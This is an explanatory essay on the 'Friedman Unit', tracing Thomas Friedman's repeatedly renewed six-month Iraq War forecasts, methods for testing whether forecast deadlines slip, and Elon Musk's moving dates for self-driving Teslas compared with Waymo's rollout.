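# The Friedman Unit: deadlines that keep moving, from the Iraq War to AI forecasts

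## Friedman's six-month forecasts about Iraq and how they became a unit

The Friedman Unit is a joke measure of time equal to six months, counted from whenever the speaker is speaking. People also call it a Friedman or an F.U. The American blogger Duncan Black, who writes as Atrios, coined the term in May 2006 to mock the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, who had been saying for two and a half years that the next few months would settle the Iraq War.

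The joke depends more on repetition than on the length of the deadline. The blog post *Units of Measure* (2007) considered a similar unit, the "DeLong", for the five years in which Brad DeLong predicted the *Washington Post* would collapse. It then dropped the idea because DeLong's forecast was new, while Friedman had made his repeatedly. Black had named a rolling deadline, which the speaker replaces with a new one, about as far ahead, each time it runs out. Critics have since made the same complaint about forecasts of self-driving cars (Black among them) and of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work.

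### The war and the columnist

A coalition led by the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 and took Baghdad within weeks. An insurgency followed. Through 2005 and early 2006, Washington promoted elections and a constitution, hoping that democracy would reconcile the country's factions. According to a paper from the Carnegie Council (2007), this produced an elected government but no reconciliation. In February 2006, bombers wrecked the Golden Dome, a Shiite shrine in Samarra, and killing between Sunnis and Shiites rose steeply. President George W. Bush responded in January 2007 with the "surge", five extra brigades, and General David Petraeus took command. In *Reflections on Petraeus's Comments On lack of Political Progress*, the historian Juan Cole (2008) wrote that about 65 civilians a day died after the Samarra bombing, and between 20 and 40 a day in early 2008. Cole credited the decline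 to the extra troops, but also to payments to Sunni guerrillas who changed sides and a ceasefire by a Shiite militia, the Mahdi Army.

Friedman wrote the *Times*'s foreign affairs column and had won three Pulitzer Prizes. In June 2006 Democracy Now!, a left-wing news program, called him one of the country's most widely read commentators. He had backed the invasion, and in a late May 2003 interview, transcribed in The Christian Science Monitor's *Thomas Friedman, Iraq war booster*, he said the war was "unquestionably worth doing". He therefore had a stake in the outcome, and when a war is going badly, its supporters are more comfortable saying it is too early to tell than saying it has failed.

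### FAIR's tally

Fairness and Accuracy in Reporting (FAIR) is a progressive group that monitors the American press. On 16 May 2006, it published *Tom Friedman's Flexible Deadlines* (FAIR, 2006), which listed a remark Friedman had made on television five days earlier alongside a dozen older ones. The table sorts all thirteen by the time Friedman named and by what he said would happen within that time. The last column shows when each forecast fell due.

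| Date | Outlet | Time named | Claim | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Nov 2003 | *New York Times* | six months | decisive | end of May 2004 |
| 3 Oct 2004 | CBS | six to nine months | we will know | April to July 2005 |
| 28 Nov 2004 | *New York Times* | "next few months" | decisive | no date |
| 25 Sep 2005 | NBC | six months | end game | late March 2006 |
| 28 Sep 2005 | *New York Times* | "next few months" | we will know | no date |
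| 18 Dec 2005 | CBS | six months | decisive | mid-June 2006 |
| 20 Dec 2005 | PBS | six months | decisive | mid-June 2006 |
| 21 Dec 2005 | *New York Times* | six months | we will know | mid-June 2006 |
| 23 Jan 2006 | Oprah Winfrey Show | six to nine months | we will know | July to October 2006 |
| 31 Jan 2006 | CBS | three to six months | end game | April to July 2006 |
| 2 Mar 2006 | NBC | six to nine months | end game | September to December 2006 |
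| 23 Apr 2006 | CNN | "weeks or months" | end game | no date |
| 11 May 2006 | MSNBC | six months to a year, "probably sooner" | we will know | November 2006 to May 2007 |

Most accounts count fourteen of these forecasts, but thirteen seems the better count. The extra item, which appears in Outside the Beltway's *Iraq* and other copies of the list, is a radio remark from 3 June 2004, when Friedman said that it might be over in a week, a month or six months, "but what's the rush?" He was asking for patience without setting a deadline.

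Five of the thirteen remarks name exactly six months and three name six to nine. The others range from weeks to a year, so six months is a fair average of Friedman's forecasts but often not the period he gave. His claims vary more than the times do. In four remarks, he says the coming months will decide Iraq's fate. In five, he says "we" will find out by the end of them, which is a forecast about what observers will know. In the remaining four, he announces an end game, usually along with one of the other two claims.

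The tally also counts some forecasts more than once. Iraq held a parliamentary election in mid-December 2005, and Friedman gave much the same assessment of it three times in four days. If a new forecast counts only after the previous one's six months have ended, the thirteen remarks reduce to about four, from November 2003, October 2004, September 2005 and the spring of 2006. Those four still amount to a deadline that kept moving, but the record does not support the fourteen separate expired deadlines that the usual phrase "fourteen times" suggests.

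The clearest evidence that the deadline kept moving comes from the last eight months, which contain ten of the thirteen remarks. In September 2005, Friedman expected clarity by late March 2006. On 11 May 2006, he expected it to take another six months to a year, though he added that it would probably take less. The two forecasts were seven and a half months apart, and the deadline had moved later by at least that much.

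### The coinage

Salon (2006) picked up the tally within a day and added Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld as another serial optimist. In a passage from his post "The Six Monthers", quoted in RationalWiki's *Friedman Unit*, Black told political candidates that they needed to work out what they would say a year later, or "two Friedmans", when Iraq was as bad or worse. He feared that the Democratic establishment was wishing the problem away.

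The criticism was also aimed at Democrats. Talking Points Memo's *The six months itch* reported that Black had also found a statement from early 2004 by Will Marshall, a centrist Democratic policy thinker, that America had "about six months to break the resistance". According to the post, Democrats wanted to attack Bush's conduct of the war, but their consultants had told them that calling for withdrawal would lose votes. Describing Iraq as always on the brink of disaster, but never past it, let them criticize Bush without calling for withdrawal.

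The term is usually dated to 21 May 2006, as in the Wikipedia text that Daisey (2012) reposted, but the exact day is uncertain. Black's post calls the Friedman time scale "newly established", which could mean established in that very sentence or a few days before. A column dated 18 May 2006, which Mitchell (2014) reprinted in *A History of the "Friedman Unit"*, says that bloggers had used the unit "for weeks", which would put the joke before FAIR's tally. But the column also mentions a lengthy Wikipedia entry on the term, which Conor Kenny, writing for the watchdog site PR Watch in early 2007, dated to October 2006. Kenny's date may be slightly late, since the commentator Daniel Pipes was already sending readers to the entry on 2 September. Either way, Mitchell's text looks like a later revision, and the second half of May remains the best estimate.

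### The unit in use

Bloggers first used the Friedman Unit to convert other people's deadlines. In June 2005, Zalmay Khalilzad, the American ambassador in Baghdad, called "the next nine months" critical, which bloggers later converted to 1.5 Friedman Units. When General George Casey said in October 2006 that Iraqis could soon handle their own security, Cernig (2006), in *A Few More Friedmans, Yet Again*, gave his estimate as "two or three Friedmans". Steve Benen described Senator Hillary Clinton's deadline of 60 to 90 days to turn the war around as half a Friedman in a post.

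Some of these conversions describe a deadline that moved, while others only restate a length of time in Friedman Units. Kenny applied the unit to Senator Joe Lieberman, whose deadline did move. In July 2006, while running for reelection, Lieberman promised that significant troop withdrawals would begin by the end of the year, one unit away. Two months after that date had passed, he asked for a political truce until the end of the summer, which Kenny scored at 1.2 units. Benen converted a remark attributed to Petraeus, that winning would take nine or ten years, into 18 to 20 units, but someone who estimates a decade at the outset has not moved a deadline.

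In 2007 Congress tried to enforce one of these deadlines. House Democrats wanted visible progress by July, while moderate Republicans would wait until September. The blog post *One Third of a Friedman Unit* (2007) took its title from that two-month gap. Even John Boehner, the Republican leader in the House, said that by September or October members would want to know how well the surge was working and, if it wasn't, what came next. *Six Months*, a commentary carried by CBS News, said that Petraeus would probably report progress despite difficulties, but that enough Republicans might still break with Bush to make the six-month deadline hold.

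The first part was correct. Petraeus and Ambassador Ryan Crocker delivered their progress report that September and appeared before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2007) on the 11th. Petraeus told Congress that no one could judge the pace of withdrawals beyond the summer of 2008 until about mid-March. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wrote that March seemed to be "the new September."

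The analysts Michael O'Hanlon and Kenneth Pollack had made a similar request on Fox News that summer. O'Hanlon wanted six more months, perhaps nine, and his request was better than most because he said how his view would change if Iraqi politics had not progressed by then. He would be far less optimistic, or would favor pushing the Iraqis to replace their prime minister. Critics replied that Pollack had also asked for another six months in March 2006.

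Petraeus's best-known six-month remark, made on NBC in January 2008, doesn't fit the Friedman Unit well. He said that commanders would be able to recognize a turning point only once it was six months behind them. He was describing a lag in the evidence rather than promising a turning point, and was, if anything, rebutting senators who had already declared victory. HuffPost nevertheless reported the remark as a request for another Friedman Unit, as did Benen in *Seeking yet another Friedman Unit in Iraq*. Benen was annoyed that six months would go by and the war's supporters would ask for six more.

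By then the joke had made it harder to argue that the next six months mattered, even for people with a specific reason to think so. *Six Months That Could Change Iraq* (December 2007) began by crediting Atrios, then argued that the next six months might really be decisive because the last of the surge brigades were due to leave in July 2008. The term also outlasted the Iraq debate. In November 2009 the journalist Spencer Ackerman asked how many Friedman Units the war in Afghanistan would need, and described the unit as a period that pundits call decisive and then endlessly extend.

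### Friedman's answers

Howard Kurtz asked Friedman about the pattern on CNN on 11 June 2006, in an exchange that Pipes transcribed. Kurtz asked whether Friedman knew he was changing position, since a recent column had said that Americans would not put up with two more years of anarchy. "Not really," said Friedman. He said that people who hated the war wanted him to declare it lost and its supporters wanted the opposite, while he was trying to "simply track the situation on the ground", where the outcome was unclear.

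That is a decent defense of being uncertain, but it does less to justify the deadlines. After finding the outcome unclear thirteen times, Friedman had some evidence of how long it stayed unclear, and he could have named a longer period or none.

Friedman stopped making these forecasts soon afterward. In his column of 4 August 2006 he wrote that "we are baby-sitting a civil war" and, according to the Palestine Chronicle's *Thomas Friedman Paints Iraq*, proposed thinking about how to disengage. The column appeared twelve weeks after the last remark on FAIR's list. He had said in May that we would probably find out in under six months, and by his own account he found out within that time.

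By December 2006 Friedman was offering a choice of "10 months or 10 years", meaning a phased withdrawal or a fresh start with at least 150,000 more troops. Ezra Klein, in The American Prospect's *The Paul and Tom Show*, thought Friedman deserved credit for "Friedman's Choice" alongside the "endlessly renewable" unit. The government could meet or miss the ten-month timetable for leaving by its own actions, whereas the earlier six-month forecasts had depended on events in Iraq. On *The Colbert Report* in September 2007, Stephen Colbert offered Friedman another six months, and Friedman conceded that there were none left. In December 2011 he asked himself whether the war had been a wise choice and answered both "No" and "Maybe, sort of, we'll see" (FAIR, 2011).

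### Whether one window was decisive

If any half-year on the list was decisive, it was the one that began on 18 December 2005, when Friedman said that the next six months would determine whether Iraq broke into three or more parts or came together. The Samarra bombing came nine weeks later. By mid-June 2006, when the six months ended, Iraq was in the worst sectarian violence of the war so far, and Friedman was close to giving up on it.

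There are good reasons to doubt that the first half of 2006 settled Iraq's direction. Iraq neither broke apart nor came together, the two outcomes Friedman had named. The civil war had also begun earlier, according to the military analyst Stephen Biddle (2007), who told Congress in July 2007 that it had been under way for "at least two years". If he is right, Samarra escalated a war that was already going on when Friedman spoke. The direction also changed again later. Petraeus told Congress in 2008 that for nearly six months security incidents had been down to a level last seen in early-to-mid 2005, according to the U.S. Army's *Petraeus Recommends Pause in Iraq Troop Reductions*.

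On 2 March 2006, eight days after the bombing, Friedman also treated the matter as still open, telling NBC that the outcome would become clear within the next six to nine months.

A major event was also likely to fall within one of Friedman's forecast windows by chance. The windows from remarks that name a number of months covered between two-thirds and three-quarters of the days from November 2003 to May 2006, depending on whether "six to nine months" means six or nine.

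## How a deadline renews itself, and how to test one

A rolling deadline usually has four features. The forecast has no resolution criterion, which is a statement fixed in advance of what would count as the forecast coming true or failing. The period is counted from whenever the speaker makes the forecast, so "six months" means a different date each time. Nobody keeps a record of the speaker's earlier forecasts. And the speaker gains something from delay, such as patience, votes or money. In Friedman's case, FAIR supplied the missing record.

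Audiences gain something too, which helps explain why they rarely complain. In a 2007 post, *Futuristic Predictions as Consumable Goods*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the Friedman Unit to argue that people consume predictions as soon as they hear them, for the pleasure or horror they bring, and hardly use them as advice about the future. The journalist Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock tell a similar wartime story in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). Kenneth Arrow, later a Nobel laureate in economics, found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless and warned his superiors. They replied that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes."

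### Vague claims and failed claims

A vague claim can't be proved wrong. In November 2004, Friedman wrote that Iraq would be "won or lost in the next few months". Nothing that happened by the following spring could have refuted him, because people could always trace a later victory or defeat back to something in those months. Calling a period "decisive" or "critical" is untestable for the same reason.

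When a precise deadline, such as "by December", passes unmet, the speaker simply sets another. Elon Musk has done this with many of his dates for self-driving cars. Some forecasts are vague as well, as when someone names a year for AGI without saying what would count as AGI, and later names another year. A resolution criterion fixes the vagueness, but it does little about replaced dates unless somebody also keeps a record of the old ones.

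Someone who says "We will know in six months" can refute that forecast by asking for more time, even though it sounds vague. Friedman did this in March 2006, about three weeks before his forecast from the previous September ran out.

### "Off on timing"

Experts who miss a date seldom conclude that they misunderstood the subject. Tetlock documented this in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, based on a study that ran for almost 20 years. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he got the idea for the study in 1984, at a committee meeting on American-Soviet relations where eminent specialists contradicted one another and ignored counterarguments. He collected 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts, or roughly 28,000 predictions, since most questions had three possible outcomes.

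According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. For each question, they divided ten points among the possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent. Tetlock scored their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities matched how often the events happened. He also scored their discrimination, which is how well they gave high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that didn't. The experts barely beat a rule that gave each outcome a one-third probability, and they did worse than simple formulas that extended the recent past. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90 percent confident, they were right about 70 percent of the time.

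CXO Advisory's chapter-by-chapter summary of the book lists experts' defenses of their failed forecasts, including "off on timing", "close call" and "bad luck". An expert who blames timing admits that the date was wrong but keeps the theory, claiming that the predicted event is still coming. Some of Tetlock's experts used this defense against the whole study, complaining that its questions covered too short a period to reveal the irreversible trends they saw. Collins points out that these experts disagreed ideologically, so only a few of them could be right about the long run. Experts also excused their own near misses, but almost none said that a rival deserved the same allowance.

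Tetlock measured how far the experts moved after a surprise, compared with how far they should have moved. Suppose an expert is 80 percent sure of a theory. If the theory is right, a government has a 90 percent chance of falling this year, and if it is wrong, a 30 percent chance. The government survives. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the expert's confidence in the theory should fall to about 36 percent. Tetlock's "foxes", who drew on many ideas, moved 59 percent as far as they should have, which in this example would leave them at 54 percent. His "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea everywhere, moved only 19 percent as far as they should have and would still be at 72 percent, confident enough to announce a new date with nearly as much conviction as before.

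The timing defense is sometimes correct, but it is still an empirical claim. An expert who makes it should have a little less confidence in the theory and explain why the new date is better than the old one.

### Plotting the dates

One test, which needs only the dates, is to plot the date of each statement on the horizontal axis and the date forecast on the vertical axis, then fit a line. A slope of 0 means the forecaster has kept to a fixed date. A slope of 1 means the forecast date slips by a year for every year that passes, so the event stays equally far off. A slope between 0 and 1 means the date slips but the event still gets nearer. A negative slope means the forecaster keeps moving the date earlier.

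The forecast interval is the time between a statement and the date it forecasts. The slope is therefore 1 plus the rate at which the interval changes. If the interval shrinks by four months a year, the slope is two-thirds.

Ten of the thirteen remarks on FAIR's list name a number of months. If we take the midpoint wherever Friedman gave a range, their slope is 1.02. Fitting a line to this list is a little crude, because a critic compiled it to show a pattern and remarks that didn't fit may be missing. Still, the slope is about as close to 1 as such data could give.

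The webcomic xkcd's *JWST Delays* applied the test in 2018 to the James Webb Space Telescope. In 1997 the planned launch year was 2007, and by 2018 it was 2021. Explain xkcd's *2014*, a reader-written guide to the comic, puts the slope at about two-thirds of a year of delay per year. Extended forward, the line showed the planned date and the current date meeting in 2026. The telescope launched on 25 December 2021, as Astronomy's *Dec. 21, 2021* (2025) recounts. The fitted line showed the history of delays but was a poor forecast. The comic's "Late 2026?" was almost five years too late, while the official date in mid-2018, 30 March 2021, was about nine months too early.

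### When "six months" can be honest for ever

An honest forecaster can also produce a slope of 1, which is the main complication. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If that rate stays constant at λ per year, the chance of still waiting after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). The median wait is the time at which this chance falls to one half:

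median wait = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.69 / λ

If an event occurs at a constant rate of 1.39 per year, or has about an 11 percent chance of happening each month, the median wait is six months, however long people have already waited. Someone who knows the rate should say "six months" today and, if nothing has happened, say it again in ten years. Large earthquakes are a rough example, because seismologists can estimate their probability over a period but can't predict the day.

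This excuse requires the forecaster to know the rate, and a long run of misses makes that hard to believe. If each six-month window has a 50 percent chance of containing the event, the chance that five in a row pass without it is 1 in 32. If the forecaster gave each window 80 percent, the chance is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. This calculation works only for windows that follow one another, and Friedman's record contains only about four of those.

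Most forecasters don't know the rate, so each miss gives them evidence about it. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds on two constant rates, one with a six-month median and the other with a five-year median. The probability of 2.5 years passing with no event is 1/32, or 0.031, under the six-month hypothesis and 0.707 under the five-year hypothesis. After such a wait, the probability of the six-month hypothesis is 0.031 / (0.031 + 0.707), or about 4 percent. The table shows how this forecaster's beliefs change in half-year steps.

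| Years with no event | Chance that the six-month hypothesis is right | Median further wait | Median date, in years from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 2.2 years | 2.7 |
| 1 | 22% | 3.2 years | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | 13% | 4.0 years | 5.5 |
| 2 | 8% | 4.4 years | 6.4 |
| 2.5 | 4% | 4.7 years | 7.2 |

The forecast interval more than triples, and the predicted date moves more than two years later for each year that passes. On the slope test, this forecaster looks worse than Friedman, whose remarks span almost the same two and a half years. But the forecaster in the table is learning from missed predictions, unlike someone who still says "six months" at the end.

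Only separate evidence of progress can justify keeping the interval short. By the end of the example, the odds against the six-month hypothesis are about 23 to 1, so restoring even odds would take evidence about 23 times as likely under that hypothesis as under its rival. The Webb telescope's engineers had evidence of progress that a trend line through past launch dates leaves out. According to a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, quoted by NASA Watch, they had finished testing the observatory's individual elements and joined them together in August 2019.

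### Why the date drifts when the probabilities are sound

A date that always moves in one direction looks like a predictable error, which a good forecaster should have removed already. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which tested how AI agents revise their beliefs, states the principle that if an agent is rational, nothing it knows now should tell it which way its beliefs will move next.

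That is slightly too strong. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable Updating about AI Risk*, calls it a common misconception that the direction of a forecaster's updates must be unpredictable. The rule requires only that today's probability equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. The blog post *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* shows how a long, steady drift can satisfy the rule if a small chance of a large move the other way balances it.

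In the six-month example, where the rate is constant, the chance that the event happens within a year is 75 percent. Six months later, the event is equally likely to have happened or not. If it has, the probability is 100 percent, and if it hasn't, the probability that it happens by month twelve is 50 percent. The average is still 75 percent. The median date, however, moves from month six to month twelve if nothing has happened by month six. Without other news, the median can only move later while people are still waiting, which is also the only time they ask for a new forecast. Anyone who collects the successive dates is therefore looking at the cases in which the event came late.

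The rule does limit how far beliefs can drift. Carlsmith notes that nobody should think it more than 50 percent likely that their probability for something will later double. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), Augenblick and Rabin derived a broader test by showing that a rational person's beliefs must, on average, move by as much as their uncertainty falls. They measured movement by the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*). In the example, both come to 0.0625 over the first six months. A forecaster who swings between 20 and 70 percent for years without becoming any surer fails the test. The test needs many forecasts and careful reporting, though, because random noise in the stated probabilities can make a rational forecaster seem to overreact.

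### What a run of missed dates leaves open

A run of failed dates discredits the forecaster's timing but does not show that the event will never come. Suppose the forecaster in the table had also allowed a 10 percent chance of "never" and split the remaining 90 percent evenly between the two rates. After 2.5 years with no event, "never" rises to 23 percent, but the five-year hypothesis rises much further, from 45 to 74 percent, because the misses have mainly ruled out a short wait. "Never" would become the most likely hypothesis only if the forecaster had initially given little weight to a long wait.

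Some projects with long records of delay did finish. In every entry for the Webb telescope from 2002 to 2006, the launch was eight years away, a slope of exactly 1. A commenter at Explain xkcd listed planned opening dates for Berlin's new airport. Between 2012 and 2017, the planned date moved from 2013 to 2022, a slope of about 1.7. Another reader objected that the last date should have been October 2020, which lowers the slope to 1.4. The airport opened that month.

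Honest warnings about improbable events will also produce false alarms. If a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, there is about a 35 percent chance that ten years will pass without one. Tetlock's experts used a version of this argument, saying that they had "made the right mistake" because it was better to be safe than sorry. Collins reports that Tetlock adjusted the scoring to allow for such reasons, and the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes. The argument works better for people who gave a low probability at the time than for those who said disaster was coming and only later mentioned the dangers of complacency.

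### What makes a forecast checkable

Forecasting tournaments remove most of these ambiguities before anyone answers. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the one that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. A typical question asked whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. A checkable forecast needs:

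- A resolution criterion that a stranger could apply. In January 2006, Friedman hoped for an "inclusive consensual government" in Iraq. "Parliament approves a cabinet with at least five Sunni Arab ministers" would have been narrower, but people could have agreed on whether it happened.
- A calendar date, such as 31 July 2006, in place of "the next six months".
- A probability. The GAO report said that NASA's Webb project was working toward a March 2021 launch but gave itself only a 12 percent chance of making it. Without that number, the date would look like an ordinary failed forecast.
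- A public record that the forecaster can't edit. Many of Tetlock's experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had given. Gardner and Tetlock proposed running tallies of forecasters' accuracy, and wanted both sides of a policy dispute to state beforehand what would make them say "I was wrong."
- A score. The tournament used the original Brier score, which takes the gap between the stated probability and the result for each possible outcome, squares it and adds up the squares. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives 80 percent to five windows in a row, and sees nothing happen in any of them, averages 1.28. Saying 50 percent every time would have scored 0.5.

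## Self-driving cars: ten years of "next year"

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, has been setting dates for self-driving cars since 2013. Whether he met a date often depends on who was responsible for the driving. In supervised driving, the car steers and brakes, but a person behind the wheel must watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. In unsupervised driving, nobody on board has to do this, so passengers can sleep or the car can travel empty. Supervised systems like Tesla's are Level 2 on the industry's scale. A Level 4 car drives without a human driver within set limits, such as the mapped part of one city, and a Level 5 car could go anywhere a person could drive. Tesla calls its Level 2 product Full Self-Driving, and later added "(Supervised)" to the name.

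At least 32 of Musk's dated forecasts had come due by the end of 2025. On a strict reading, 28 failed, three came partly true and one came true. The one that came true was narrow. In June 2025, Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home on the 28th, and a car made the 15-mile trip on time. As with Friedman, the total counts some forecasts more than once. For example, in May and July 2023, Musk said three times that the cars would drive themselves, or drive better than people, by the end of that year.

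He also forecast many different things, including a drive from Los Angeles to New York with nobody touching the controls. In October 2016 he promised it by the end of 2017, and in February 2018 he said it would take "three months, six months at the outside", but Tesla missed both dates.

### Falling asleep at the wheel

The slope test works only if every forecast is about the same event. Musk has made four forecasts of when people would be able to fall asleep in a Tesla and wake up at their destination.

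| Forecast made | Date named | Forecast interval |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | 2023 | eight to nine years |
| May 2017 | about May 2019 | two years |
| February 2019 | end of 2020 | 22 months |
| April 2025 | end of 2025 | eight months |

Musk made the February 2019 forecast on a podcast by ARK Invest, a Tesla shareholder. *Tesla's Self-Driving Cars Are Almost Ready to Pick You Up* (Newcomb, 2019) reported it the same day. Musk guessed that sleeping during a drive would be safe "probably towards the end of next year". He was more certain ("That is not a question mark") that in 2019 a Tesla would be able to pick up its owner in a parking lot and complete the trip without help.

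Between May 2017 and April 2025, a span of 7.9 years, Musk's predicted date moved 6.6 years later. It slipped by a little over 0.8 years per year, compared with 1.02 for Friedman, so by Musk's own estimates the event was getting closer by about two months a year. If that trend continued, the predicted date would arrive in 2029. But the trend is based on only three points, and a similar extrapolation was badly wrong for the Webb telescope.

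Musk's October 2014 forecast complicates this pattern, because by May 2017 he had moved the date about four years earlier. A line fitted to all four forecasts has a slope of only about 0.4. The 2014 forecast was the most cautious, and it missed by less than the next two.

Demonstrations may explain some of the optimism. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, has recalled a perfect ride around 2014 in a car from Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. But people can learn little from one perfect ride about a failure that occurs once in a thousand trips. In May 2017, just after naming a date two years away, Musk said that a car that worked 99.9 percent of the time would still not be safe to sleep in.

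### A million robotaxis

Musk's best-known forecast dates from April 2019, when he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. In a story carried by Carrier Management, Reuters reported the forecast slightly differently, as "over a million cars with full self-driving", along with a promise of robotaxis in some American markets in 2020. Reuters also reported that Musk had already missed a 2018 target and that he admitted he was often late.

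The roboticist Rodney Brooks challenged the forecast on Twitter. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies, replied that if a million Tesla robotaxis were working in 2020, he would eat them, and Brooks agreed to join him. On 4 December 2026, Texas, Tesla's main market, listed 1,958 of the company's vehicles as authorized to drive without a human, though some may not have been carrying passengers.

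Investors sued in February 2023, alleging that Musk's statements about the timeline amounted to securities fraud. In September 2024 the judge accepted Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism, and dismissed the suit, though the investors could file again. That label doesn't fit a forecast like Musk's of February 2019 well, since it named a year, described the trip and, by his own account, was not in doubt.

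### What Tesla delivered

In January 2025 Musk said that Tesla would launch "unsupervised Full Self-Driving as a paid service in Austin in June". The service opened on schedule on 22 June, but only to invited riders, and a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car. Some cars began running without an employee inside seven months later, in January 2026.

After that the service grew fairly quickly. Tesla started driverless rides in Dallas and Houston in April 2026, in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, and in Fort Worth and San Antonio in November. In September it put the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a safety driver still sits in every car.

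Tesla owners are still waiting for unsupervised driving. In July 2025 Musk expected it in customers' own cars, in some places, by the end of that year. Shareholders asked about it again on an earnings call in October 2026, and Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave the second quarter of 2027 as the new date. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, pointed out that the plan had changed as well as the date. Buyers had been told since 2016 about a car that would take them wherever they wanted to go, but Elluswamy was describing cars that owners add to a fleet managed by Tesla, which would drive themselves only where Tesla's taxis already operate.

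Earlier forecasts had also come true only in a weaker form. In August 2022 Musk hoped to have self-driving "in wide release" in the United States by the end of the year. That November Tesla offered its software to every North American customer who had paid for it, but drivers still had to supervise. Anyone scoring Musk's record therefore has to decide whether a forecast counts as met when Tesla released only something close to what he described.

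### The forecasts due at the end of 2026

Four of Musk's larger forecasts fall due on 31 December 2026. The table shows how they stood on 5 December.

| Made | Forecast for 2026 | Position |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Cybercab in production | True on a small scale: 1,224 registered in Texas |
| April 2025 | "Millions of Teslas" driving themselves in the second half of the year | About 2,000 authorized in Texas |
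| July 2025 | Owners can add their cars to Tesla's fleet | Put off to the second quarter of 2027 |
| January 2026 | Driverless cars in "a quarter and half of the United States" and dozens of major cities | Eight cities in two states |

The January forecast depended on regulators' approval, and Musk did not say whether he meant a share of the population or of the land. Measured by land, Tesla is far from meeting it. Its eight driverless service areas total about 1,600 square miles, roughly half a percent of Texas and Florida combined.

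At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, Musk said he was 99 percent confident that the company's unsupervised self-driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). He was more cautious minutes later, replying "The taxi life is a hard life" when an investor asked about owning a Cybercab.

This forecast at least has a probability attached, and if it fails, its Brier score will be 1.96, nearly the worst possible. But scoring it requires agreement on what "work" means. According to trend.at's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026), Musk added that availability would depend on regulators. If a country bans driverless Teslas throughout 2027, nobody can show that the software would have failed there.

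A smaller deadline, for European and Chinese approval of Tesla's supervised system, moved back ten months in a little over ten months. In January 2026 Musk expected both approvals in February. The Chinese business reporter 刘 (2026) writes in *特斯拉股东大会划重点* that at the December meeting he hoped for both that same month. Tesla did not control the decision, and there was progress in between. Ehsan reports that nine EU countries had approved the system by the third quarter.

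### Waymo

While Musk was missing his deadlines, Waymo built a driverless taxi service. The service began in the suburbs of Phoenix and had reached 14 cities by September 2026, when *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported the addition of Denver, San Diego and Tampa. In October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could now hail a car without being screened first. Later that month, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) described expansions in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within a single week.

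Waymo completes more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Using data from California's regulator, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that the company completed about 357,000 a week in that state in September. Waymo drove nearly half its miles there without a passenger, so the technology works but has not yet proved to be a good business.

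Waymo and its rivals missed dates too. Comments under the blog post *First We Change How People Behave* (2019) list several. In 2017 Waymo said it would offer fully driverless rides within "months". Uber projected in 2016 that it would build 13,000 autonomous vehicles by 2019, and four months later raised the figure to more than 75,000.

After enough missed deadlines, many people concluded that self-driving cars were "10 years away and always will be", as Matthew Yglesias put it in *Self-driving cars are underhyped*. Yglesias thought this pessimism had become a bigger mistake than the earlier optimism, because Waymo was already selling rides in Phoenix and San Francisco.

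Some skeptics now make a narrower claim. *About Those Driverless Cars and the Political Power Play Behind Them* (2026) cites Musk's over-promising and argues that "insuperable barriers" may make driving without any human involvement impossible. Waymo isn't a counterexample, since its cars depend on detailed local maps and on remote staff who advise them when they get stuck. But its taxis do run without drivers, which earlier skeptics had doubted would happen.

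### Atrios, Quiggin and Brooks

Duncan Black, who blogs as Atrios, was one of those skeptics. In October 2015, the blog post *Atrios programming in some extra misses* (2015) criticized his "repeated statements that self-driving cars won't happen" and predicted that he would have to admit he was wrong in about five years. Waymo gave its first driverless rides within that time. Black was still skeptical in 2018, when Drum's *Three Cheers for Driverless Buses!* described him as "once again mocking the concept".

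*First We Change How People Behave* quotes a 2019 objection from Black that was about business as much as engineering. He wrote that the companies wanted to run urban taxis yet saw pedestrians as a problem, and "Cities are made of pedestrians." He had a point about the companies' attitude, and he was right to distrust their schedules. But if he meant that self-driving taxis would never work in cities, he was wrong, because Waymo has since built a large business in San Francisco, where there are many pedestrians.

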